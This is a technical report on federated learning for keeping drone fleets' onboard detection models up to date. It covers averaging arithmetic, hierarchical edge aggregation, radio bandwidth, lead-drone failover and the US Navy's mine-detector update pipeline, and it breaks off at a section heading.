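# Federated learning for drones: keeping onboard models in step with a central model, and the security of their updates

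## What is federated learning, and how does it keep a drone fleet's models up to date?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays in many separate places. Each device or site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting model changes to a server, which combines them into a new shared version. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it with phones in mind, so that the shared model could improve while photos and typed messages stayed on the phone. Drone operators have a related problem. A drone's small onboard model can become outdated as the world below changes, and the footage that could correct it sits on the aircraft or at a field site, often with a poor radio link.

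### A detector that goes out of date

A drone might carry a detector, a model that finds vehicles in camera images and draws a box around each one. If its developers trained it on summer footage of farmland, it can miss cars in January, when the roads are white and the cars have snow on their roofs, because the images no longer resemble its training data.

Moving to a new place can do the same damage. In *The MONET dataset*, Riz, Caraffa and colleagues (2023) flew the same thermal camera over two rural sites in Cyprus, a runway and a dirt road. They scored detectors by average precision, a 0-to-100 measure that falls with missed objects and false alarms. On the runway test images, a detector trained on the runway scored 46.2, while the same type of detector trained on the dirt road scored 18.0. On the dirt-road images, the detector trained there scored 32.7 and the one trained on the runway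 scored 21.3. Time of day also differed between the sites, so terrain does not explain the whole gap.

Snowy footage is hard even for detectors trained on it. In *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)*, Mokayed, Sozos and colleagues (2023) trained and tested three common detectors on drone video from northern Sweden, most of it snowy. The detectors' average precision was between 45 and 56 on a lenient version of the measure that accepts a box if it overlaps the true one by half. The paper lists 82.5 for one of those detectors on footage of a university campus, though scores from different datasets are only loosely comparable.

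Adversaries also deliberately change what drones see. RNL's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a note from a University of Texas laboratory, describes Russian military vehicles painted with vivid stripes that the classifiers on Ukrainian drones had not learned to recognise. Todd Humphreys of the laboratory expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, because developers retrain on thousands of images of striped vehicles, the other side repaints, and the cycle repeats. The practical question behind the rest of this report is how quickly a fleet can get through that cycle.

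### Weights, training and inference

A detector of this kind is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions that turns pixels into boxes and names. The numbers it multiplies by are the model weights, and a small detector has a few million of them. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match known correct answers. Inference runs the trained model on new pictures without changing the weights.

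Training and inference need very different computers. *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), places training in central data centres because of the data and computing power it takes. It places inference, for small specialised models, on processors that fit in the device, such as Nvidia's Jetson. The data centre is the cloud, and the device in the field is the edge. Inference on the drone matters most where the enemy jams radio links, since the drone can go on recognising things without a connection. But every drone then holds its own copy of the model, and someone has to keep all those copies current.

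### Two ways to improve the detector

The ordinary way to update a drone fleet's model is central retraining. Crews collect the winter footage and send it to a server, where people mark the vehicles in it. Engineers then retrain the model and send the new weights to the fleet. An hour of video at an assumed, modest rate of 4 megabits per second comes to 1.8 gigabytes. Anyone who intercepts the footage and breaks its encryption, or gets into the server's archive, can see the images and learn where the drone flew and what it was filming.

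In federated training, the footage stays where the drone or its field site stored it. A training program runs there and uploads a contribution, which is the change in the model's weights. Its size depends on the model and not on the amount of footage, so ten minutes of video and ten hours produce contributions of the same size. An interceptor can learn far less from a contribution than from footage, but can still learn something. McMahan and colleagues give an example from text, in which the contribution of one simple kind of model reveals exactly which words the user typed. Using larger models and summing contributions from many participants make such attacks harder but not impossible.

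Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning for Object Detection*, compared central and federated training on drone images of military targets. They split a labelled dataset among four participants and measured average precision at the half-overlap threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1. Detectors trained on one participant's share alone averaged 0.467. Central training on all the data raised this to 0.732, and federated training achieved most of that gain, reaching 0.714, without pooling the data. However, the four participants were rented cloud servers rather than drones, and the work comes from Sherpa.ai, which sells the federated learning platform it tested.

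In the same experiment, each participant sent and received about 16 megabytes each way per round, or 320 megabytes over ten rounds. When the team capped every connection at 600 kilobits per second, training took 3 hours 20 minutes instead of 2 hours, with little effect on accuracy. Central training took 4 hours 30 minutes, probably because one machine did the work that the federated set-up shared among four. None of the machines had graphics processors, so a real data centre would be much faster.

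The federated fleet's 320 megabytes equals less than eleven minutes of the video assumed above, so it is far less data than hours of raw footage. But if a crew picks out 600 useful stills at half a megabyte each, they total only 300 megabytes, and federated learning saves nothing. Small models need little data, and CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian companies deliberately train them on small datasets so that they can retrain them quickly when conditions change.

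### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues called their algorithm federated averaging. One round of it goes as follows.

1. The server picks some or all of the participants and sends each the current central model.
2. Each participant trains that model on its own data for a fixed number of passes.
3. Each sends back its new weights, or equivalently the change from the weights it received.
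4. The server takes a weighted average, in which a participant with more data counts for more, and the result becomes the central model for the next round.

The local training in step 2 is ordinary gradient descent. The program measures the model's error on a small batch of images, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. For example, if the slope of the error is −2 at a weight of 0.50, raising the weight reduces the error. With a step size (the learning rate) of 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × (−2) = 0.52. A participant takes many such steps before sending an update, which saves communication. Sending an update after every step would also produce a sound model, but it would take many more rounds.

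For step 4, let *w* be the current value of a weight, *w*ₖ its value after participant *k* has trained, *n*ₖ the number of training examples participant *k* used, and *n* the total over everyone in the round. The server computes

*w*(new) = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × *w*ₖ

which is the same as adding the weighted contributions to the old value:

*w*(new) = *w* + Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × (*w*ₖ − *w*)

Take three drones and a model with a single weight, which starts the round at 0.50.

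| Drone | Training images | Weight after local training | Contribution | Share of the average | Effect on the central model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.6 | +0.060 |
| B | 300 | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.3 | −0.018 |
| C | 100 | 0.90 | +0.40 | 0.1 | +0.040 |

The effects add up to +0.082, so the new central weight is 0.582. A real server does the same arithmetic for millions of weights at once. Drone C's change was by far the largest, but the formula applied only a tenth of it. If C is the only aircraft that has flown in snow so far, the central model will be slow to learn about snow, because the formula scales each drone's change by how much data the drone has, regardless of how much that data is needed.

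The averaging also depends on every drone starting from the same model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-reading networks from different random starting weights, and their average performed badly. When the two networks started from identical weights and then trained on different data, the average performed better than either network. A round of federated averaging meets this condition as long as every drone has the current central model, but drones that have been out of contact may not have it.

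### The coast drone and the forest drone

The data drones collect almost inevitably differs from one drone to another. A drone patrolling a coast records boats, glare and open water, while one working over forest records tracks, shade and vehicles partly hidden by trees. Such data is called non-IID, meaning it is not "independent and identically distributed". Even when both drones are working properly and neither has been compromised, their updates will still move the model's parameters in different directions.

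Suppose a model had only one weight, and the coast drone's error was lowest at 0.2 and the forest drone's at 0.8. Their average, 0.5, would suit neither. Real detectors have millions of weights, enough to handle more than one habitat, and pooled training can do quite well. When Riz and colleagues trained one detector on both of their sites, it scored 42.1 on the runway and 36.3 on the dirt road, well above what a detector trained on one site scored on the other. The runway images even improved results on the dirt road, where the detector trained only on that site had scored 32.7. On the runway, the shared detector scored about four points less than the one trained only there, so a shared model can suit the fleet as a whole but work less well for one drone than its own model would.

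Federated averaging can produce a worse model than training on pooled data, because each participant takes many steps towards its own best weights before the server averages them, and the average of two local optima may not be the best compromise. Suppose a coast drone and a forest drone have equal amounts of data, and their errors are 4(*w* − 0.2)² and (*w* − 0.8)², so the coast drone's error rises faster as *w* moves away from its optimum. Training on the pooled data would settle at *w* = 0.32, with a combined error of 0.288. If each drone instead trains until it reaches its own optimum, the server averages 0.2 and 0.8 to get 0.5, and the combined error is 0.45. Further rounds do not help, because both drones return to the same two values. Shorter local training avoids this, but requires more rounds and more time on the radio.

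McMahan and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments. With very long local training, one of their language models stopped improving or got worse. In another test, they divided images of handwritten digits among 100 simulated devices so that most held only two of the ten digits. The model then took 229 rounds to reach 99 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 when every device had an even mixture. However, an uneven split was faster when they trained a model on lines from Shakespeare's plays, with one simulated device per speaking role. It needed 41 rounds, compared with 192 for an even split. The team suggested that this might be because a few roles had a lot of text.

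There is less evidence for drones. The Sherpa.ai split was only moderately uneven, and the overall loss was small, but the score for radar installations fell more sharply, from 0.681 under central training to 0.603 under federated training, while the score for soldiers rose from 0.614 to 0.652. An operator who looks only at the fleet-wide average would miss both changes. Training separate coast and forest models could address this, although each would have less data to learn from.

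### Contributions go up, releases come down

In one half of the loop, a single server collects contributions from many senders, and in the other it sends releases to many drones. Central retraining also sends releases to drones, so a fleet that never uses federated learning still has to deliver them safely.

If a drone's contribution is lost on its way to the central model, that round's average is missing one share, and the next round can make up for it. A late contribution may no longer fit the current central model. A corrupted contribution goes into the average, where its effect depends on its size and its share. Deliberate corruption is called poisoning. In the other direction, a drone that misses a release of the central model keeps flying with an outdated one, perhaps for weeks. A forged release is worse than a forged contribution because it replaces the drone's entire model instead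 of being averaged with other contributions. A genuine but bad release affects every drone that installs it.

A server can combine the drones' contributions more often than it releases a new model, for example by combining them every night and releasing a model once a month, after testing. It can also collect contributions through ground stations that do some of the combining first.

### Reasons for and against

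People usually give three reasons for using federated learning in a drone fleet. It saves bandwidth, within the limits worked out above. It avoids transmitting footage and storing it in a central archive. It also lets parties train a shared model on data they can't hand over because of laws, security classification or commercial interests, and this benefit is probably the hardest to get any other way.

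However, federated learning needs a computer that can train a model as well as run it, and enough power for that computer. McMahan and colleagues assumed phones that were charging and connected to an unmetered wireless network. The nearest equivalent is a drone on the ground between flights, or its ground station.

Labels are a harder problem. Training needs the correct answers, and McMahan and colleagues gave three marks of a suitable task, one of which is that labels arise naturally from use. When someone types a sentence on a phone, for example, each word they type is the correct answer for a model learning to predict the next word. Drone footage doesn't come with boxes drawn round the cars. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues avoided the issue by using images that already had labels. *Learning on the Fly* (2026) uses a large vision model to draw the boxes that train a small drone detector,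 so the small model can inherit the large one's mistakes. In *Enhancing Vehicle Detection under Adverse Weather Conditions with Contrastive Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) first trained part of a detector on unlabelled drone video, which is easy to collect. This raised average precision on the Swedish snow footage from 61.3 to 70.2, though they still needed labelled images to complete the training.

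The last drawback follows from the main advantage, which is that the footage stays on the drones. An engineer with the footage could open a strange image and see whether it shows a new kind of camouflage, a dirty lens or a wrong label. The server receives only a few million numbers from each drone, so it is hard to tell whether an unusual set comes from a drone that has seen something new or from one that is broken or controlled by an enemy.

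## How does learning pass through drones, edge nodes and the cloud?

In the simplest federated set-up, every drone exchanges weights directly with one central server. That server may be hundreds of kilometres away, and the whole fleet may share one satellite or long-range radio link to it. Drones working in the same area can usually reach each other, or a nearby ground station, much more easily. Hierarchical federated learning therefore puts edge nodes between the drones and the cloud. Each edge node combines the weights from nearby drones and sends only the result over the long link.

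An edge node can be on the ground or in the air. *Federated Learning in UAV-Assisted MEC Systems* (Cheriguene, Jaafar and Yanikomeroglu, 2025) describes computing on ground servers, on drones flying up to about 300 metres, and on airships or aircraft at 17 to 25 kilometres that can stay up for months. A drone that serves as the edge node for its neighbours is a lead drone, or "cluster head" in the technical literature. It can move with the group but has far less power and flying time than the alternatives.

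### Averaging in two stages

*Client-Edge-Cloud Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) extended federated averaging to this three-layer arrangement. Two numbers, *k*₁ and *k*₂, set how often the edge nodes and the cloud combine models.

1. Every drone starts from the same central model and takes *k*₁ training steps on its own data.
2. Each drone sends its weights to its edge node, which takes the usual weighted average and returns the result to the group.
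3. The drones train for another *k*₁ steps from that group model, and the edge node averages again, until it has done so *k*₂ times.
4. Each edge node sends its group model to the cloud. The cloud averages the group models and sends the result to every drone.

The fleet therefore reaches the cloud once every *k*₁ × *k*₂ steps. With *k*₂ = 1 the method is ordinary federated averaging.

Splitting the average into two stages doesn't change the result by itself. In the earlier example, drones A, B and C ended a round with weights of 0.60, 0.44 and 0.90 after training on 600, 300 and 100 images, and the new central weight was 0.582. If A and B share an edge node, their group average is 0.547, based on 900 images. Combining it with C's 0.90 in a ratio of nine to one gives 0.582 again. The edge node has to send its image count along with the average, because if the cloud counted both values equally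 it would get 0.723.

The result changes when *k*₂ is above 1, because the groups then train separately for longer and their models diverge. A larger *k*₁ similarly makes models within a group diverge, but it reduces local radio time.

Liu and colleagues worked out how far the averaged weights can stray from those that central training on all the data would produce. When the error has a single valley, the limit is

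*h*(*k*₁*k*₂, Δ) + ½(*k*₂² + *k*₂ − 1)(*k*₁ + 1) *h*(*k*₁, δ)

Here Δ measures how much the groups' data differ from the whole fleet's, and δ measures how much the drones' data differ from their own group's. The function *h* grows exponentially with the number of steps and is zero when the data do not differ. For a fixed product *k*₁*k*₂, the limit is lower when *k*₁ is small and *k*₂ is large. If every group has a similar mixture of data, Δ is zero, the first term disappears, and raising *k*₂ does much less harm.

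A simulation tested this with 50 devices and five edge servers, training a model to read handwritten digits. Each device had images of only one digit. In the mixed groups, each edge server's ten devices covered all ten digits; in the uneven groups, they covered only five. The simulation assumed that reaching the cloud took ten times as long as reaching an edge server. The table gives the time and device energy needed to reach 85 per cent accuracy.

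| *k*₁ | *k*₂ | Time, mixed groups | Energy, mixed groups | Time, uneven groups | Energy, uneven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 385.9 s | 29.4 J | 405.5 s | 30.8 J |
| 30 | 2 | 251.1 s | 21.9 J | 312.4 s | 28.6 J |
| 15 | 4 | 177.3 s | 10.1 J | 218.5 s | 26.9 J |
| 6 | 10 | 97.7 s | 19.0 J | 148.4 s | 28.9 J |

In every row, updates reach the cloud after 60 steps, so the gain in time comes from averaging more often at the edge. Energy use falls at first because the devices need less training, then rises because they transmit so often. The rise was much steeper for a larger image model with 5.85 million weights. Going from no intermediate averaging to ten edge averages per cloud exchange cut its training time from 30.5 hours to 13.7 but raised its energy use from 7,118 to 13,135 joules. A battery-powered fleet might prefer an intermediate number of edge averages.

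Hierarchical averaging can also fail to reach its target accuracy when data is uneven. *Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Networks* (2019), a survey, reports that it missed a 90 per cent target in some simulations, for example when the groups differed a lot or there were many edge servers. Drone groups could easily have this problem, because drones within radio range of each other tend to fly over the same terrain. One lead drone may collect data only from coast and another only from forest.

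### How much a shared radio link can carry

A detector with 3 million weights, stored at 16 bits each, occupies 48 million bits (6 megabytes) and takes 48 seconds to send at 1 megabit per second. If twenty drones each send a contribution and receive a separate copy of the new model over one shared link, the round takes 20 × 2 × 48 seconds, or 32 minutes. If only four lead drones use the link, it takes 6.4 minutes. If those four contact the cloud only every fifth round, the average falls to about 77 seconds a round.

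One radio broadcast can reach many receivers, so the cloud may need to send the new model only once. The contributions still have to be sent to the cloud separately, since each one is different.

| Long-link time per round | Separate copies down | One broadcast down |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty drones, every round | 32 min | 16.8 min |
| Four lead drones, every round | 6.4 min | 4 min |
| Four lead drones, every fifth round | 77 s | 48 s |

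These figures assume that the link carries 1 megabit of model data per second, one transmission at a time, with no losses, encryption overhead, or competing video or control traffic. They also leave out the local exchanges. If the sixteen ordinary drones had to reach their leads over the same channel, a round that included the cloud would again take 32 minutes, because there would still be twenty two-way exchanges. Lead drones save time only if the local links are faster or can run in parallel. With a separate 1-megabit-per-second channel for each group, the local exchanges would take 6.4 minutes and the whole round would take 12.8 minutes.

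The detector in *Federated Learning for Object Detection* required sending about 16 megabytes each way, so the same twenty drones would take about 85 minutes to exchange it directly.

A drone's radio link also changes as it flies. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Pipelined Split Federated Learning for Foundation Model Fine-Tuning in UAV Networks*, point out that a round often lasts more than ten seconds, but earlier studies treated the signal as constant during a round or used an average. Some designs plan the flight around the exchange of models. In the mathematical model of *Joint Trajectory, Sensing, and Computation Co-Design for UAV-Assisted Federated Edge Vision* (2026), a drone finishes its survey, hovers while it trains on a chosen part of its data, and then flies straight back towards the edge server to upload. In *Energy-efficient Federated Learning for UAV Communications*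 (2025), the drone is the edge node and must hover while ground devices send it their models, so learning takes up flying time as well as radio time.

### Choosing a lead drone

A good lead drone has plenty of battery left, can reach both its members and the cloud, and will stay near its group. *Steady and Energy-Efficient Multi-Hop Clustering for Flying Ad-Hoc Networks (FANETs)* (2025) describes a way to choose leads in drone networks in general. Each drone broadcasts a stability score, then joins the highest-scoring suitable neighbour whose score is higher than its own. A drone with no such neighbour becomes a lead, and the next-best drone within direct range becomes its backup.

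When the group comes within range of a ground station, the station recalculates the drones' scores from their relative movement and remaining energy. It transfers the lead role if another drone scores significantly higher, and regroups the drones if the average score drops too low. Requiring a clear margin presumably keeps the role from switching back and forth between two similar drones. In a federated fleet, the score should also reflect each drone's link to the cloud, since the lead has to send a whole model over it.

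### When a lead drone is lost

A group of drones can keep what it has learned even if it loses its lead drone. In Liu and colleagues' algorithm, every member receives the group model after each local average, so the remaining drones still have the latest one, along with their own training since then. A replacement lead can collect their weights and continue. The fleet does lose the missing drone's data and latest training, and the group's progress doesn't reach the central model until a replacement takes over.

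In *A Resilient and Energy-Efficient Smart Metering Infrastructure Utilizing a Self-Organizing UAV Swarm* (2025), the operator names a backup for the lead drone before the mission. The backup takes over immediately after a crash or lost connection, or earlier if the lead drone predicts its own failure. *FBFL* (2025) instead lets the devices choose new aggregators themselves. It tested this in five simulated runs by shutting down two randomly chosen aggregators. The model's error rose slightly, then began falling again after the network reorganised.

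The rest of the system also has to keep working when devices or servers become unavailable. *Flotilla* (2025), a software framework for federated learning, uses regular "heartbeat" messages to track which devices are available, and can average their model updates once a set number have replied. It also stores the server's state elsewhere so that training can resume after the server fails.

Another approach avoids relying on one aggregator. *ERIS* (2026) gives each piece of the model to a different aggregator, so a failure delays only part of the update. Accuracy hardly changed when up to half the links failed at random, although training took more rounds. Random failures are a fairly easy test, however, because a jammer or a hill would cut off neighbouring drones together. A lead drone under enemy control is worse than a missing one, since it can alter its whole group's contribution.

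### Grouping drones by terrain

A drone's battery level and signal strength don't show whether it is about to leave a forest for a city. *Domain-Aware Hierarchical Federated Learning for UAV Swarms Across Heterogeneous Environments* (Mahmood, Shakeel and colleagues, 2026) added terrain to both the grouping and the model.

Each drone summarises its recent input by the mean and variance of every input value, and the system groups drones with similar summaries. The system also uses each drone's planned path and likely position errors to estimate the chance that the drone will be in a different zone at the next cloud exchange. It adds 0.2 to this risk score if the drone's predictions have recently become unusually uncertain. A drone can lead only if its score is at most 0.3. Energy limits and a deadline rule out further candidates.

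This grouping is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' analysis, which favours groups that each contain a mixture of data. Mahmood and colleagues deal with the differences between groups by splitting the model. All drones train a shared backbone, the layers that extract useful features from the input. City, village, forest and lake zones each have their own final layers, called a head, and each drone trains the head for its current zone. During prediction, a small gate network uses a summary of the input to pick a head, or blends the two most likely heads if its confidence is low. The layers that rescale values to suit a drone's own data stay on that drone.

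The lead drones average their members' backbones by amount of data. The cloud then uses Fisher-weighted merging, which gives each weight in each group's model its own importance. The importance comes from how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in that weight. For one weight with value *w*ᵢ and importance *P*ᵢ in group *i*, the merged value is

*w* = Σᵢ *P*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / Σᵢ *P*ᵢ

In the earlier coast and forest example, a plain average of the two drones' weights gave 0.5, while pooled training gave 0.32 because the coast drone's error rose four times as steeply as the forest drone's. Merging with importance scores of 4 and 1 also gives (4 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) / 5 = 0.32. In a real network, the scores only approximate how the error behaves, and Mahmood and colleagues note that their mathematical result for the merge does not guarantee better accuracy.

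The team simulated 40 drones, 12 of which changed zone during the mission. The drones sorted lists of 24 artificial numbers, rather than images, into five classes, including person, vehicle and water. The team shifted the numbers by a fixed amount in each zone and deliberately made some pairs of classes hard to tell apart. Training lasted 100 rounds, with regrouping and a cloud exchange every five rounds.

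The full method reached about 97 per cent accuracy. When drones moved from forest to city, it stayed at about 96 per cent and then approached 97. Ordinary federated averaging ended at 82 per cent in that test, a standard hierarchical method at 93, and one that also used event-driven synchronisation at 95. The team also added the components one at a time, starting from the standard hierarchical method at 93.2 per cent:

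| Component added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grouping by similar environment | 94.0% |
| Risk of changing zone | 94.8% |
| Separate heads | 95.6% |
| Gate | 96.3% |
| Complete method | 96.8% |

The order of the additions could affect how much each one seems to contribute. The published error bars cover variation over the last five rounds, not over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell whether differences of about one point are reliable. The artificial zones also suit the method well, since a fixed shift in the inputs directly changes the mean that the gate uses, while real forests and villages have less tidy boundaries.

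The paper describes an exhaustive search for the best grouping, but 40 drones and four groups allow about 10²⁴ assignments, so the reported search time of 0.18 seconds must reflect a much smaller search. The method also sends the cloud a separate training correction for every drone, each about as large as the backbone. A lead drone's upload therefore grows with the size of its group, which cancels much of the bandwidth saving that lead drones are supposed to provide.

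### Learning without a server

Drones can also average their models with their neighbours' without a central server. *TASER* (2026) studies a swarm where each drone trains on its own data and communicates only with the drones next to it. *AirFed* (2025) requires a minimum signal strength for exchanges and gives more weight to drones with a record of reliable work.

Suppose three drones are in a line, with weights of 0, 0 and 0.9, and only adjacent drones can communicate. After each drone averages its own value with its neighbours', the weights are 0, 0.3 and 0.45. The third drone's value affects the first only after a second exchange, when the first drone's weight becomes 0.15. If they keep averaging without further training, all three settle at about 0.257 instead of the true average of 0.3, because the middle drone has more neighbours and so more influence. Better weighting can correct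 this, but information still takes several exchanges to cross a large swarm, and there may never be one agreed central model to test and release.

The advantage of learning without a central server is that no single loss stops it. *Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Distributed Asynchronous Federated Learning with Adaptive Termination Detection* (2025) tested such a system, in which participants don't wait for each other. Twelve participants, four of which crashed, finished sooner than eight participants with no crashes. Learning continued even when all but one had failed. However, these were crashes of whole participants, which are easier to handle than a swarm that splits in half and trains two different models.

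In a small swarm, one drone can be both a participant and the coordinator. *Tiny-DroNeRF* (2026) does this with very small drones that jointly build a three-dimensional model of a scene. The coordinator briefly trains a starting model on its own data, shares it with the other drones, and then averages all the drones' updates each round.

### Sending less

The remaining way to save radio time is to send smaller updates. In one version of its method, *Tiny-DroNeRF* keeps a map of occupied space on each drone and exchanges only the rest of the model. Other methods send the numbers at lower precision. At the extreme, a drone sends one bit per weight to indicate whether the weight should go up or down, and the edge node takes a majority vote. This cuts an upload for the 3-million-weight detector from 48 seconds to 3.

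Voting gives each change the same weight, whatever its size. In the earlier three-drone example, drone C's change of +0.40 would count the same as drone A's +0.10, so training may need more rounds. *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) combines this kind of voting with encryption in a two-level hierarchy. Tests on human-activity data used five groups of six devices. A group could lose three devices, or have one missing and another sending false data, without affecting the result. As failures rose further above that limit, accuracy fell to 91, 72 and then 40 per cent. The encryption also adds traffic, so the 3 seconds is a best case.

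Adapters save bandwidth in a different way. With low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the drone freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a layer whose weights form a *d* × *h* matrix *W*₀, the corrected layer is

*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *h* columns, and *r*, the rank, is small. The drone sends (*d* + *h*) × *r* numbers instead of *d* × *h*. A 512 × 512 layer has 262,144 weights, while its rank-4 adapter has 4,096, or 1.6 per cent. Zhou and colleagues propose adapters for drones partly because they also reduce the memory needed for training, although they tested their system only in simulation.

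The saving is greatest in large models. *Closing the Semantic-Edge Gap* (2026) puts adapters at a fraction of a per cent of a model's weights and suggests resending only the adapters when the environment changes. Small drone detectors have smaller layers, so adapters make up a larger share of their weights. A typical layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 36,864 weights, and a rank-4 adapter for it has 2,560, or 7 per cent. Even so, the twenty-drone exchange would fall from 32 minutes to a little over two without lead drones. Lead drones would still be useful where most of the group can't reach the cloud.

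Averaging adapters is harder than averaging ordinary weights. Suppose one drone has *B* = 1 and *A* = 2, and another has *B* = 3 and *A* = 4. Their corrections, *B* × *A*, are 2 and 12, which average to 7, but averaging *B* and *A* separately gives 2 × 3 = 6. One fix is to freeze *A* at the same value on every drone and send only *B*, which also halves the traffic. *Federated Parameter-Efficient Adaptation for Interference Mitigation at the Wireless Edge* (2026) mentions this fix but found that ordinary averaging worked well enough for cleaning up radio signals.

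That may not hold for a varied drone fleet. *Ravan* (Raje, Askin and colleagues, 2025) reports that adapters lose accuracy in federated training when participants have different data and computing power. Its modified adapters improved accuracy by 2 to 8 per cent over earlier methods of this kind on image and language tests. *RBLA+* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which weaker devices can train only smaller adapters, so the server must combine adapters of different sizes.

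Every drone also needs the same frozen base model, because an adapter corrects one particular set of weights and could make a different version of the detector worse.

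## How are fielded drones' models updated today?

Militaries publish little about how they maintain their drones' software, and some may do more than they disclose. The programmes they have described mostly retrain models centrally, on the ground. Federated training has reached trials between ground sites, and training during flight is still at the research stage.

| Case | Status | Where training happens | Federated? |
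|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy mine-hunting drones (Project AMMO) | In service | Government cloud | No |
| Ukraine's battlefield-data platform | In service | Defence ministry's platform | No |
| US Navy Project COD | Trial | "At the edge", without further detail | Not stated |
| Scaleout's work with the Swedish Air Force | Trial | Ground nodes | Yes, according to the company |
| Scaleout and AI Verse's synthetic-image project | Announced | Field sites | Planned |
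| Training in flight | Research | The drone | In some designs |

### Six months to update a mine detector

The best-documented case is the US Navy's underwater drones, which use sonar to search the seabed for mines. A recognition model on the drone marks suspicious shapes, and sailors check the images. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that sailors used to go through the footage themselves to tell fish traps from explosives.

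Beck and Plumb (2025), in *DIU and CDAO*, describe Navy mine-hunting drones that raised false alarms after moving to new waters, because a mine on sand looks different from a mine among rocks or debris. Douglas Beck then ran the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, and Radha Plumb ran the Pentagon's AI office. Correcting the drones' model took six months and involved flying hard drives around. Beck and Plumb blame the Pentagon's "federated information security environment", a term unrelated to federated learning that presumably means separate networks, each with its own security rules.

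Maintenance schedules added to the delay. *Mean time to effect* (2026), a blog post by Navy contractor Domino Data Lab, explains that updates to the recognition software were tied to hardware maintenance cycles. A finished model could therefore wait on shore while the drones kept using the outdated one.

The Navy and DIU started Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) in 2022 to separate the two schedules. They considered 30 proposals and chose five companies. DIU's *Fiddler Labs*, a catalogue entry for one of them, lists the parts of the pipeline they were to build, which work in roughly this order:

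1. Software monitors the model in use and flags data that no longer resembles what it trained on.
2. Crews get the recorded data off the drone.
3. Developers retrain the model with the new data.
4. Another tool converts the model to run on the drone's particular processor.
5. The team checks the new model and sends it to the drones.

The five companies supply the tools, while according to ExecutiveBiz, the models' developers include Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The developers work in a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for the US government. The last step is sending the model to the drone, which the Navy can now do when the drone surfaces, without lifting it out of the water.

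This is central retraining with better tools. None of the published accounts describes a drone training its own model or a server averaging contributions.

### Six days or two weeks

The Navy tested the full update cycle in the autumn of 2023 at an exercise called an Integrated Battle Problem. Commander Eli Ford, who helped manage the programme, said the participants collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and got the updated models back to the operators. Officials and the main contractor have since given several figures for how much faster this was than before.

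| Who gave the figure | Sending a model to the drones | Retraining a model |
|---|---|---|
| Domino Data Lab, June 2024 | 6 months to 2 weeks | 12 months to 2 weeks |
| Domino Data Lab, later case study | 6 months to 6 days | 12 months to 6 days |
| DIU's project leader, 2024 | 6 months to under a week | Not given |
| Beck and Plumb, January 2025 | 6 months to "a few days" for the update | Not given separately |

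The two-week figures come from a press release by Domino Data Lab (2024), and the six-day figures from Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*. The two otherwise describe the work in almost the same words. DIU's announcement, as summarised by ExecutiveBiz, gave a 97 per cent cut in updating time during the exercise. A 97 per cent cut from six months leaves about five and a half days, which fits the later, six-day figure, whereas two weeks would be a 92 per cent cut. The company may have started with a cautious estimate, or the process may have got faster. It is also unclear whether retraining and delivery overlap. If they don't, and each takes six days, a new model takes twelve days to reach a drone.

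All the accounts report a large reduction, and DIU's officials had less reason than a vendor to exaggerate it, although it was their project too. But these figures measure speed, not how many more mines the retrained models found or how many false alarms remained. Alex Campbell of DIU told Bloomberg that the AI tools had halved the time needed to search the seabed, with ten fewer sailors and missions two days shorter. Those gains come from having a recognition model at all, and are little evidence of how often the Navy needs to retrain it.

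The Navy's first contracts with the five companies had a combined ceiling of $7.5 million. The Navy then gave Domino a $16.5 million award in April 2025, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). A year later, it gave Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million, which Stone (2026) reported for Reuters in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* while the Navy was clearing the Strait of Hormuz. The software combines sonar with camera images, tracks how well different models perform in the field and sends out corrections.

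Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, told Stone that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in a week rather than a year. His example was hypothetical and came from the seller, and the Navy had no immediate comment. The $99.7 million is a ceiling, so the Navy may spend less.

Mine-hunting suits this kind of updating. The drones surface regularly, and searching one area can take days or longer, so a model that arrives within a week is still useful. Updating is less advanced on other unmanned craft. In September 2025, UxSAI's *Computer Vision (CV) Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems*, a call for developers of maritime detectors, still listed "deploying models over the air" as a challenge, along with getting training data and running models on limited hardware.

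The Navy has also looked at doing more of the work away from data centres. In Project COD (Common Operational Database), three companies tested software for sharing data between unmanned craft with poor or no connections, in tests that ended with an exercise in Bahrain. DIU's *Department of Defense Successfully Deploys Commercial AI Solutions for Critical Maritime Domain Awareness* (2024) credits one of the companies, Syntiant, with "retrainable AI models at the edge". This means that the models can be retrained, but DIU doesn't claim that any craft retrained its own model during a mission.

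### Scaleout's ground nodes

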